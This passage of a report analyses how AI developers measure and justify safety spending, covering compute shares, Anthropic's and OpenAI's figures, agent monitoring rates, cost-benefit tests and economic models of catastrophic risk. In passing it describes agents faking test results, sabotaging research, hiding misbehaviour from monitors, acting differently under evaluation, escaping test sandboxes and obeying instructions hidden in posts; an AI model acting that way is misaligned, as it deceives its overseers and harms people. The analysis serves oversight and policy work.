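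Compute is an imperfect measure of safety spending because some of the most useful safety work needs very little of it. The scenario exercise for the coding agent, estimated earlier to cost about $330,000, took almost nothing but people's time. A company could run ten such exercises a year and barely change the share of its compute that goes to safety.

Knowing how a company splits its research budget between compute and staff helps in estimating what share goes to safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI paper (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), proposes that companies report their "capital share", the percentage of all AI research and development spending that goes to compute. Suppose the capital share is 80%, and safety gets 6% of the compute budget but 20% of the staff budget. Safety then gets 8.8% of total spending, with 4.8% from compute and 4% from staff. The 6% compute figure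 alone would understate safety's share by about a third.

### How one company can report 3, 6 or 15 percent

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research and development. Of the research half, $300 million pays for work that is plainly about safety, such as testing whether the model can break out of a sealed system. Another $450 million pays for dual-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable. The remaining $4.25 billion pays for making the model more capable.

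| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain safety work ($300 million) | All compute ($10 billion) | 3% |
| Plain safety work ($300 million) | Research and development compute ($5 billion) | 6% |
| Plain safety work and all dual-purpose work ($750 million) | Research and development compute ($5 billion) | 15% |

All three answers are honest if the company states its method. It could also count half of the dual-purpose work as safety work and report 10.5%.

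Choosing the total is the simpler problem. Research and development compute is probably the better total for judging a developer's priorities, because it covers the work where safety and capability compete for the same chips. If the company doubled its customers and left its research unchanged, safety's share of all compute would fall from 3% to 2%, even though the company had cut no safety work. But research compute leaves out the filters that screen customers' requests, which can use a lot of processing. In a blog post on their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown in which these filters take 4% of all compute, as much as all non-capabilities research.

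A share can also rise because the total shrinks. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, so other research is about 6% of the research total. After a deliberate slowdown, capabilities research takes 19% and other research 11%, which makes other research about 37% of the research total. Its share has grown sixfold, although its use of compute has not quite tripled.

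Dual-purpose work is harder to classify, because the label depends on what somebody thinks the work is for. Teaching a coding agent to stop faking its test results makes it both safer and a better product, so a company would pay for that even if it had no interest in safety. The same is true of teaching a model to ask before it spends a user's money.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, they look for a definition that a company can't escape by renaming its projects. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. Using the same rule to measure the share of spending that goes to safety would give a low figure, but one that is hard to inflate.

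They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense when the aim is to limit compute, but a safety budget built on the same rule would leave out most of the work of finding scenarios.

They also want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. A company could test its own bookkeeping by having two people separately sort the same 50 projects. If the two disagree about projects that use a third of the compute, the resulting share is too uncertain to quote to the nearest percent.

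### Anthropic's week in July

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measures how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee the agents doing it, and how the company allocates its compute. The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety, which according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) includes alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

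Anthropic calls the figure conservative. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company classified as capability work any work that advanced safety and capability equally. This method is closer to the 6% row than to the 15% row in the invented company's example. It still leaves room for judgement, because someone had to decide which projects advanced both equally and which leaned towards safety.

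A second figure, 12%, came with the first, and news reports disagree about what it measures. It is almost certainly the share of research carried out by AI itself that goes to safety. Soni, Infobae, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* all report it this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead takes it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. That reading is possible, but no other report shares it, and EconoTimes published more than a month after the others.

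If so, AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because 12% of anything larger would be more than 6% of the total. The news reports don't mention this limit. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, safety work took about 4% of the remainder. Safety work therefore took a larger share of the AI-driven research than of the rest. The reason can't be determined from the two percentages. Safety projects may be easier to hand to agents, or the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute, may count as human-led.

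Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6% to 12% as the share of the company's computing resources that went toward "safety monitoring". This is wrong, or at least far too narrow, because Anthropic reports its oversight of agents separately and safety research includes much besides monitoring. The percentages also apply only to compute for AI research and development, not to all of the company's computing, much of which serves customers.

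One week is a small sample, because training runs make compute use vary widely from week to week. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute a week. In a week with a large training run, when all research uses 100 units, the safety share is 6%. When the run ends and the total drops to 60 units, the share rises to 10% with no increase in safety work. Soni writes that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, which should help, as long as the company doesn't choose which weeks to report after seeing the results.

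Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. The 6% of compute could therefore correspond to a much larger share of researchers. Anthropic could clarify this by also publishing the share of its researchers who work on safety.

### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic's draft share prospectus, which became public in October 2026, is the other place to look for its spending. According to Wall Street Journal reporting on it, quoted by thezvi, a newsletter about AI, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. It has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Neither these totals nor the headcount of about 5,300 separates safety from other work.

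Anthropic's prospectus lists ways in which its models could cause harm, because American companies have to warn investors about risks. The commentator thezvi thinks it plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. A company selling shares does have an incentive to present safety as part of a good product rather than as a large cost that could grow.

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was above $7.3 billion. As a rough estimate, if we assume that $6 billion of it went to AI research and development, six percent of that $6 billion would be $360 million.

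That number gives a sense of scale and not much more:

- The $6 billion is an assumption. The totals above don't show how Anthropic divided its compute between research and customers.
- The 6% comes from one week in July, and the computing bill covers January to June.
- A share of processing is not exactly a share of cost, since older chips may be cheaper to run or rent for the same work.

The result also leaves out salaries, outside testers and all other non-compute costs. Even so, $360 million would pay for more than a thousand scenario exercises like the one for the coding agent, at $330,000 each, so a developer of this size can't plausibly cite cost as its reason for not having done one.

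### OpenAI's two 20 percents

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years.

OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the team used.

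The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was about to buy much more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would have been due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. Once the company was using 250 units a year, those 5 would have been 2% of its compute. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have grown with the company's total.

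OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that the system monitors the company's riskiest work and that OpenAI doesn't intend to bill customers for the extra compute. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add about 5% to the company's total.

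The two figures therefore cover different things. The 2023 pledge was for research into an unsolved problem, and the leadership could defer it from one quarter to the next. Monitoring is an ongoing part of risky work and grows automatically with it. It is harder to put off because the work isn't supposed to go ahead without it. Adding the two percentages, or concluding from them that OpenAI commits more than Anthropic, would be a mistake because they are shares of different totals.

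### Headcounts and paper counts

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable safety share. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, but it concedes, according to Business Today, that the industry has no standard method. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that all frontier companies should regularly report how they divide their compute, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

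Some of the evidence on safety spending comes from counting staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI, and that about 16 were left. A fall of nearly half within months is useful to know about even if the numbers are inexact. But this was one former employee's estimate, and it left out people who tested current models or policed misuse, so it can't show what share of OpenAI's staff worked on safety. Outside counts based on professional networking profiles are also limited, because they depend on how people describe their jobs.

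Counting research papers is easier than measuring spending, but more misleading. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles dealt with safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence about any one developer.

Publication counts are close to useless as a measure of a single company's priorities, because most of its capabilities work is never published. Developers like to publish safety research, which is good for their reputation and seldom helps a rival, but they keep the methods behind their best models secret. If a company has 50 safety projects and 600 capabilities projects, and publishes 40 of the first and 60 of the second, safety accounts for 40% of its papers but under 8% of its projects. Publication counts can still show which safety topics a company works on.

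Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by estimating researcher headcounts and the distribution of compute from public sources. They suggest that governments collect in confidence the figures that companies consider too sensitive to publish, and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry. Such totals would show whether developers as a group were spending more or less on safety, but wouldn't help anyone judge whether a particular company was contributing its fair share.

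### Tracking safety as AI takes over research

The share of a company's resources that goes to safety will be harder to interpret as AI agents do more of the research. If a company's safety team shrinks from 200 people to 120, the company may have cut its effort, or the team may be getting more done with the help of agents. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of research, and several would help tell these cases apart.

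The most direct measure is a survey asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work, with separate results for safety teams and for teams that build more capable models. Safety teams may report a smaller speedup. Chan and colleagues point out that progress on safety may be harder to automate because it is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. An agent can try a thousand ways of raising a test score overnight, but it is much less clear what score it should raise to make a model honest. If capabilities work became five times as productive and safety work only twice as productive, safety work could fall behind even if a company held its safety share at 6%.

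A weakness of surveys is that people are bad at judging their own productivity. Chan and colleagues suggest checking survey results with experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together on the same tasks, though the experiments take much more effort. They also want companies to use automatic time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time. Staff may well object to this on privacy grounds.

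For most companies, headcount, compute distribution and capital share are the easiest metrics to start with because the raw data already exist. Companies still need a reliable way to sort compute by purpose, which is difficult when work is dual-purpose. Chan and colleagues designed these three metrics to measure how far research has been automated, not how much effort goes into safety. A rising capital share, for instance, would suggest that machines are replacing researchers. It could also mean that fewer people are left who understand the work well enough to catch a mistake.

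### What the money buys in human attention

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks each agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's figures show that the system reviewed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month and 700 a day.

A second system reads the records of what agents have already done. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must read between about 50 and 100 million a week.

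People therefore review about 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. At two hours each, those 50 would take two or three full-time staff. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people, or about 8% of Anthropic's workforce. No company is likely to hire that many reviewers, and most of them would spend their days on false alarms. The sorting therefore has to be largely automatic, and safety depends on whether the software ranks the right 50 highest.

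Reviewers can't answer that question by reading those 50, because they are the cases the software ranked as most serious. A better check would be to have people also read a random sample of the others. If they read 300 in a week and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the others were serious, which would still allow for nearly 1,000 missed cases that week. Lowering that limit to 100 cases would require reading about 3,000 transcripts a week. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, or around 12 full-time reviewers, which looks affordable for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

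The low rate of blocked actions could mean that individual agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic infers, or that the monitors miss most misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an agent to sabotage research in a controlled test and counting how many of its attempts the monitors catch. If they caught 90%, and if all 21,000 actions blocked in August were harmful, about 2,300 other harmful actions would have got through. This would be a rough estimate, because real misbehaviour may not resemble what an agent does under instruction.

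Another of their metrics measures results instead of effort. A company would re-examine code and analyses produced by agents, count the defects, and compare work that people reviewed closely with work that received little or no review. If close review made no difference, the reviewers would be more useful elsewhere. Evidence that it halved defects would be a much stronger argument for hiring more reviewers than any percentage of the company's compute.

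## Deciding how much is enough

Even a reliable figure for a company's safety spending doesn't show whether the company spends enough. A company can decide how much is enough in three main ways. It can set aside a fixed share of its budget, as a group of prominent AI researchers has urged. It can pay for each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, which is how many American judges approach negligence and how economists approach public spending. Or it can decide how safe the system must be and then spend whatever that takes, as in aviation.

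### At least one-third of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a fixed share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper by 25 academics that *Science* published in May 2024. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 25, said in a University of Oxford press release about the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, that a third "should be the minimum".

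The argument for more safety research is that some problems have to be worked on directly. Developers can get a more capable model by training a bigger one, but that won't teach them how to supervise a system that is good at producing convincing false answers. Few people have worked on such problems, so more research has a reasonable chance of making progress. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

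None of this shows why the right share is a third instead of a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe it as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so the figure is best read as a claim about priorities. Their category is also broad, including reducing bias, predicting what future models will be able to do, and defending society against AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's 6% covers a narrower set of activities and measures compute instead of money, so the gap between 6% and 33% is less informative than it looks.

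A company could reach a third by relabelling its existing work. The hypothetical company that could honestly report 3%, 6% or 15% would have a strong incentive to find a definition that gave 33%. Regulators could respond by counting all dual-purpose work as capabilities work and having auditors check a sample of projects. That would make cheating harder but also discourage useful work that improves the product.

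Staffing is a more practical problem. A company that went from 6% to 33% within a year would need more than five times as much safety work, and there may not be enough experienced researchers to do it well. Extra compute also seems likely to bring diminishing returns. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economics working paper, assumes that doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% would speed up learning about safety by only about a fifth, though nobody has measured this relationship.

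Supporters could reply that a company can raise the share over several years, fund outside researchers and give more of the work to AI agents. For public funders, Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Funders then pay for results, so they waste less money if good projects are scarce.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a share measures spending, not safety. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, while a company with a weak model might have nothing useful to spend a third on. Besides the share, Bengio and colleagues want developers to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. The advantage of a share is that an auditor can check it before anything goes wrong.

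### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

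American law's best-known formula for how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

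Hand didn't put numbers into his formula. He held that the barge owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night. The duty depended on the circumstances, and a developer's duty can likewise change when its agent gets a new tool or a new group of users.

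The top scenario in the coding agent's register was that the agent uses a credential it finds to break into another company's system, with an expected loss of $6 million a year. Suppose the company is considering two controls. A list of approved addresses would cost $2 million a year and prevent 80% of the break-ins. That would save $4.8 million a year, so the list passes Hand's test. A login monitor would cost $1.5 million a year and stop half of the remaining break-ins. With the list in place, the expected loss is already down to $1.2 million a year, so the monitor would save only $0.6 million, which is less than it costs, and it fails the test.

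Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a break-in spreads through a widely used supplier and causes $10 billion in losses. This raises the expected annual loss by $10 million, to $16 million. If the controls reduce the expected loss from this disaster in the same proportions as for ordinary break-ins, the monitor also passes.

| Control | Cost a year | Saving from ordinary break-ins | Saving with the rare disaster included |
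|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved addresses | $2 million | $4.8 million | $12.8 million |
| Login monitor, added to the list | $1.5 million | $0.6 million | $1.6 million |

The decision about the monitor depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The monitor is worth buying only if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 9 in 10,000. The company would need about 3,000 years without such a disaster to rule out a chance of 10 in 10,000 with 95% confidence from experience alone.

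The calculation is still useful because it narrows a vague argument about how much is enough to the question of whether the chance is above 9 in 10,000. The company can ask a panel of experts that question and record their reasons. If most of them put the chance at 1 in 100, the monitor is clearly worth buying. If their answers range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the people approving the budget should know that the calculation hasn't shown whether the monitor is worth buying.

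The order in which the company considers its controls can also change which ones it buys. In the example of the $6 million loss without the disaster, if the company considered the monitor first, it would save $3 million for $1.5 million and approve it. The list would then prevent 80% of the remaining $3 million, saving $2.4 million for $2 million, so the company would approve that too. Buying both would leave it $1.9 million ahead, but buying only the list would have left it $2.8 million ahead. The company should therefore compare every combination of controls instead of approving them one at a time.

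### What an economist would have a country spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, partly because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid.

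His main argument uses the value that American agencies put on safety measures, about $10 million per life saved. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, spending 5% to 10% of income every year could be appropriate, provided the spending works.

To allow for spending that works only partly, Jones builds a model with these baseline assumptions:

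- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and the danger comes at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

The best level of spending in this model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today. Giving modest weight to one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

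Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. If the result is below 1, the country should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, it would be 0.6.

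Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a risk of around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. But they compare a risky future with one in which the danger is gone, so the figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a budget for research that might fail. They call current underinvestment "colossal", which is convincing only if more money would buy more safety.

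These results support the view that the world as a whole spends too little on safety research, unless that research is close to useless. A single developer learns less from them, because its money may be more or less effective than the average. The results also can't be converted into a share of a company's budget, because one percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 40 times what Anthropic spent on computing capacity in 2025.

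### Whether customers or researchers should give up the compute

A company that decides to do more safety work has to take the compute from something else. In a paper published in November 2026, Gan considers whether it should come from customers or from capability research. Gan models one AI company during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The modeled period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

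Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research slows progress. Halving that research's share would delay the end of the period by about four months. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of danger, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of the current level and makes customers wait longer for better models.

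In the main example, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive over the period. If the company spends the extra compute evenly, safety research's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company spends more of the extra compute early, the chance falls to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% about halfway through the growth in capability. Starting early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces every later danger, and because the services customers lose are less valuable before the models improve. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

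Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends largely on whether customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. If they can use all of it straight away, they benefit greatly from finishing sooner, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they can't use any of it, delay hurts them less, and capability research should give up some compute too. It should also do so when the safety budget is large, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last.

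The answer also changes when capability research takes more than about 64% of compute. The extra safety compute should then come from that research, because slowing it causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure is above the threshold, but it includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share may be below 64%.

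The percentages for catastrophe are assumptions or results calculated from them, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and chose the split of 50%, 5% and 45% himself. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In a variant of the model where the danger continues, one of the fixed allocations leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The argument for spending early seems more useful than any of the numbers, though it would weaken if safety research became much more productive later.

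Gan's calculation also shows that a spending limit can minimize risk for a given loss of service without making that risk tolerable. Few people would consider a 51% chance of losing control of AI safe enough.

### Why competition lowers spending

A company deciding for itself will usually spend less than Jones or Gan would recommend for society. One reason is that much of the harm falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. In the credential scenario, suppose the developer bears $1 million of the $3 million loss from each break-in, and the company whose system the agent entered bears the other $2 million. The developer's own expected loss would be $2 million a year. The list of approved addresses would reduce that loss by $1.6 million but cost $2 million, so a developer that counted only its own losses would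 reject it, even though it would reduce total losses by $4.8 million.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates the pressure to race into impatience for the rewards, disregard for harm to others, and the wish to be first. It builds on work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

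Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it wouldn't. If a catastrophe would hurt a company just as badly whoever caused it, the danger gives that company no reason to let a rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up at a steady rate. Both race when the danger is low, but once it is high enough they will pause for the sake of their own profits, as long as they haven't already gone too far beyond what is safe.

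The disagreement seems to depend on whether a company believes that its own restraint reduces the danger. Restraint might do so when there are only two firms and they can see each other's progress. If several firms are working in different countries and some hide what their models can do, each can more easily conclude that the disaster will happen anyway. OpenAI's complaint that pausing alone in September 2026 had put it at a disadvantage suggests that real companies feel this pressure.

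Liability can correct part of the problem by making developers pay for harm to others. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Liability can help even if it works imperfectly. If the companies the coding agent breaks into recovered half of their losses on average, the developer's expected loss would rise from $2 million to $4 million a year. The list of approved addresses would then save the developer $3.2 million, which is more than the list costs.

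Liability works less well for the $10 billion disaster. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $9 billion. Even if the developer paid in full for every ordinary break-in, the login monitor would save it only about $0.7 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the monitor.

Compulsory insurance could help close that gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would make developers take minimum precautions against catastrophe, because insurers aren't racing to build AI. An insurer that had to pay the whole $10 billion would want the monitor installed. It would still have to guess the probability of the disaster to set a premium, and it would need enough money to pay the claim. A policy capped at $500 million would leave most of the problem unsolved.

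Shared rules deal with competition more directly, since a company that follows them knows its rivals must do the same. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes risk thresholds for AI that carries out AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety work or into serving customers. National rules don't remove the fear of foreign rivals. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. That would address the cause of the problem, but it is much harder to arrange than an insurance requirement.

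### A required level of safety

In aviation, the regulator sets the safety standard, and a manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets it before putting it into service, even if fixing the design would cost more than the expected compensation. Bengio and colleagues want governments to set limits for frontier AI in the same way, and developers to write safety cases to prove that they stay within them. *Affirmative safety* (2024) also draws on established risk management practice for the standards that advanced AI should meet.

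Suppose a regulator allowed the coding agent to break into other companies' systems no more than once every ten years. It currently does so twice a year. The list of approved addresses would lower that to 0.4 times a year, and adding the monitor would lower it to 0.2, still twice the limit. The company would have to find another control, restrict what the agent can reach, or withdraw it. The monitor's cost, which decided the matter under Hand's test, would no longer be relevant.

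A limit of this kind can be very expensive. If the last control cost $5 million a year and prevented one break-in every ten years, the company would be paying $50 million to avoid $3 million of harm. That would be hard to justify for ordinary break-ins. Spending that much makes more sense for harms that money can't repair, or when the $3 million average includes a small chance of something far worse.

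One advantage of a required level is that it adjusts to the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so a company with a weak model would have little to prove. A fixed share would make that company spend the same proportion as everyone else. A required level also gives companies no reason to relabel projects, because nobody would be counting their spending.

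The main difficulty is showing that an AI system meets the required level. At a million runs a year, the limit of one break-in every ten years means one in 10 million runs. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the company would need about 30 million realistic trials without a break-in. An aircraft maker can rely on parts with known failure rates and a design that stays the same for years, but an AI company may replace its model every few months, and the old results may not apply to the new one.

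Tests of AI also have weaknesses that tests of an aircraft wing don't. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system may behave differently during an evaluation than in use, and attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

A required level works best when the company can meet it through something an engineer can inspect. For example, an engineer can confirm that the network used for a hacking test has no connection to the internet, and an auditor can check this again a month later, even though nobody can prove that the coding agent will never try to get out of the test. A harm such as large-scale manipulation of voters has no comparable safeguard to inspect, so a precise limit might only give a false impression of control.

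The public has a stronger claim than developers to choose the limit on acceptable risk, through a regulator, because it bears much of that risk. Stelling and colleagues found that developers have so far been vague about how much risk they would accept. Developers also have an interest in choosing a limit they already meet.

### Matching the method to the risk

A company can use different methods for different harms. Hand's test suits frequent, limited harms, such as the deleted databases in the register, where the company has records of what happens and can compensate the customer. If five databases are lost each year and each loss costs $200,000, a 20% error in either number rarely changes the decision.

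A required level works better for the agent escaping a hacking test, or for any scenario that could destroy the company or permanently harm outsiders. The calculation is least reliable for these scenarios, and the company wouldn't get a second chance if it was wrong. The company should set the required level before anyone knows what it will cost to meet, for the same reason that it should set test thresholds before it sees the results.

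Neither method provides much money for basic research. A project to understand how models represent their goals won't reduce the expected loss of any entry in this year's register, so it fails Hand's test. It also may not help meet a limit that applies next month. Yet without such work, the company may have no way to show in three years that a far more capable agent is safe. A fixed share protects this research from managers who need a result by the end of the quarter, and Bengio and colleagues wanted the share mainly for research.

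According to Gan, the AI Futures Project combines methods in a similar way, with a minimum share of compute for safety research and a monthly ceiling on risk. If a company has spent the minimum and is still above the ceiling, the ceiling should take priority, and the company should delay the work or reduce what the agent can do until risk is back under the ceiling.

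## How this work relates to ethics review

Ethics reviewers ask whether the company should accept the project or the customer at all, while safety staff ask what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The methods for deciding how much safety is enough mostly rest on the assumption that the project will go ahead, so a company can weigh every precaution correctly and still sell a product that it should never have built.

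Ethics reviewers and the people who anticipate dangerous uses both study harm, often in the same meetings, so their work is easy to confuse. Their work differs when a product does exactly what its buyer wants. For example, if a government uses an agent to find and arrest journalists, making the agent more reliable makes the harm worse.

### A surveillance agent under both reviews

Suppose a city police force offers $20 million for an agent that watches street cameras, picks out people on a watch list, searches their public posts and sends officers a file on each one.

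Safety staff would treat this agent much like the coding agent, with an inventory, scenarios and tests. It might obey instructions hidden in somebody's post, start compiling files on a suspect's relatives without being asked, or identify the wrong person. If the cameras see 500,000 people a day and the agent wrongly matches 1 in 10,000, the police receive files on 50 innocent people a day. Better software might cut that to five.

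None of this helps decide who belongs on the watch list, or whether the police should scan half a million faces to find a bicycle thief. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a procedure that the company piloted for such questions. Reviewers look first at the end use, such as whether the surveillance is targeted or indiscriminate, then at the user, and finally at possible safeguards. Any acceptable use must meet four norms from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. A police force that had used earlier tools to follow peaceful protesters would do badly on these norms, however accurate the new agent was.

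The reviewers could refuse the sale or attach conditions. They might allow searches only for people named in a court order, and require an independent auditor to read the logs. The court-order rule has little effect unless software enforces it, so the work then returns to the safety staff, who have to build the restriction, try to break it and report how often it fails.

| | Safety staff | Ethics reviewers |
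|---|---|---|
| What they ask | What could this agent do wrong, and how can the company prevent it? | Should this police force have such an agent? |
| What they look at | Error rates, attacks on the agent, logs | The law, the customer's record, the people under surveillance |
| What improves the case | Wrong matches fall from 50 a day to five | The force agrees to get a court order for every search |
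| What stops the sale | The lock on searches fails in testing | The force insists on watching protests |

A weapons sale also raises separate questions for safety staff and ethics reviewers. If an agent proposes targets for a military drone, safety staff can measure how often it mistakes a bus for an army truck. Even if the agent never makes that mistake, ethics reviewers still have to decide whether the company should help choose targets.

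It makes sense to hold the ethics review before testing, since a refusal then saves months of work. But the reviewers should look again once they have the test results, because their first decision rests partly on guesses about how well the agent works.

They also need a way to learn what happens after the sale. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company began the review that led to the cut-off only after the newspaper's report.

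### How a case moves through review

Most companies begin a review with a form. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses their answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 such reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

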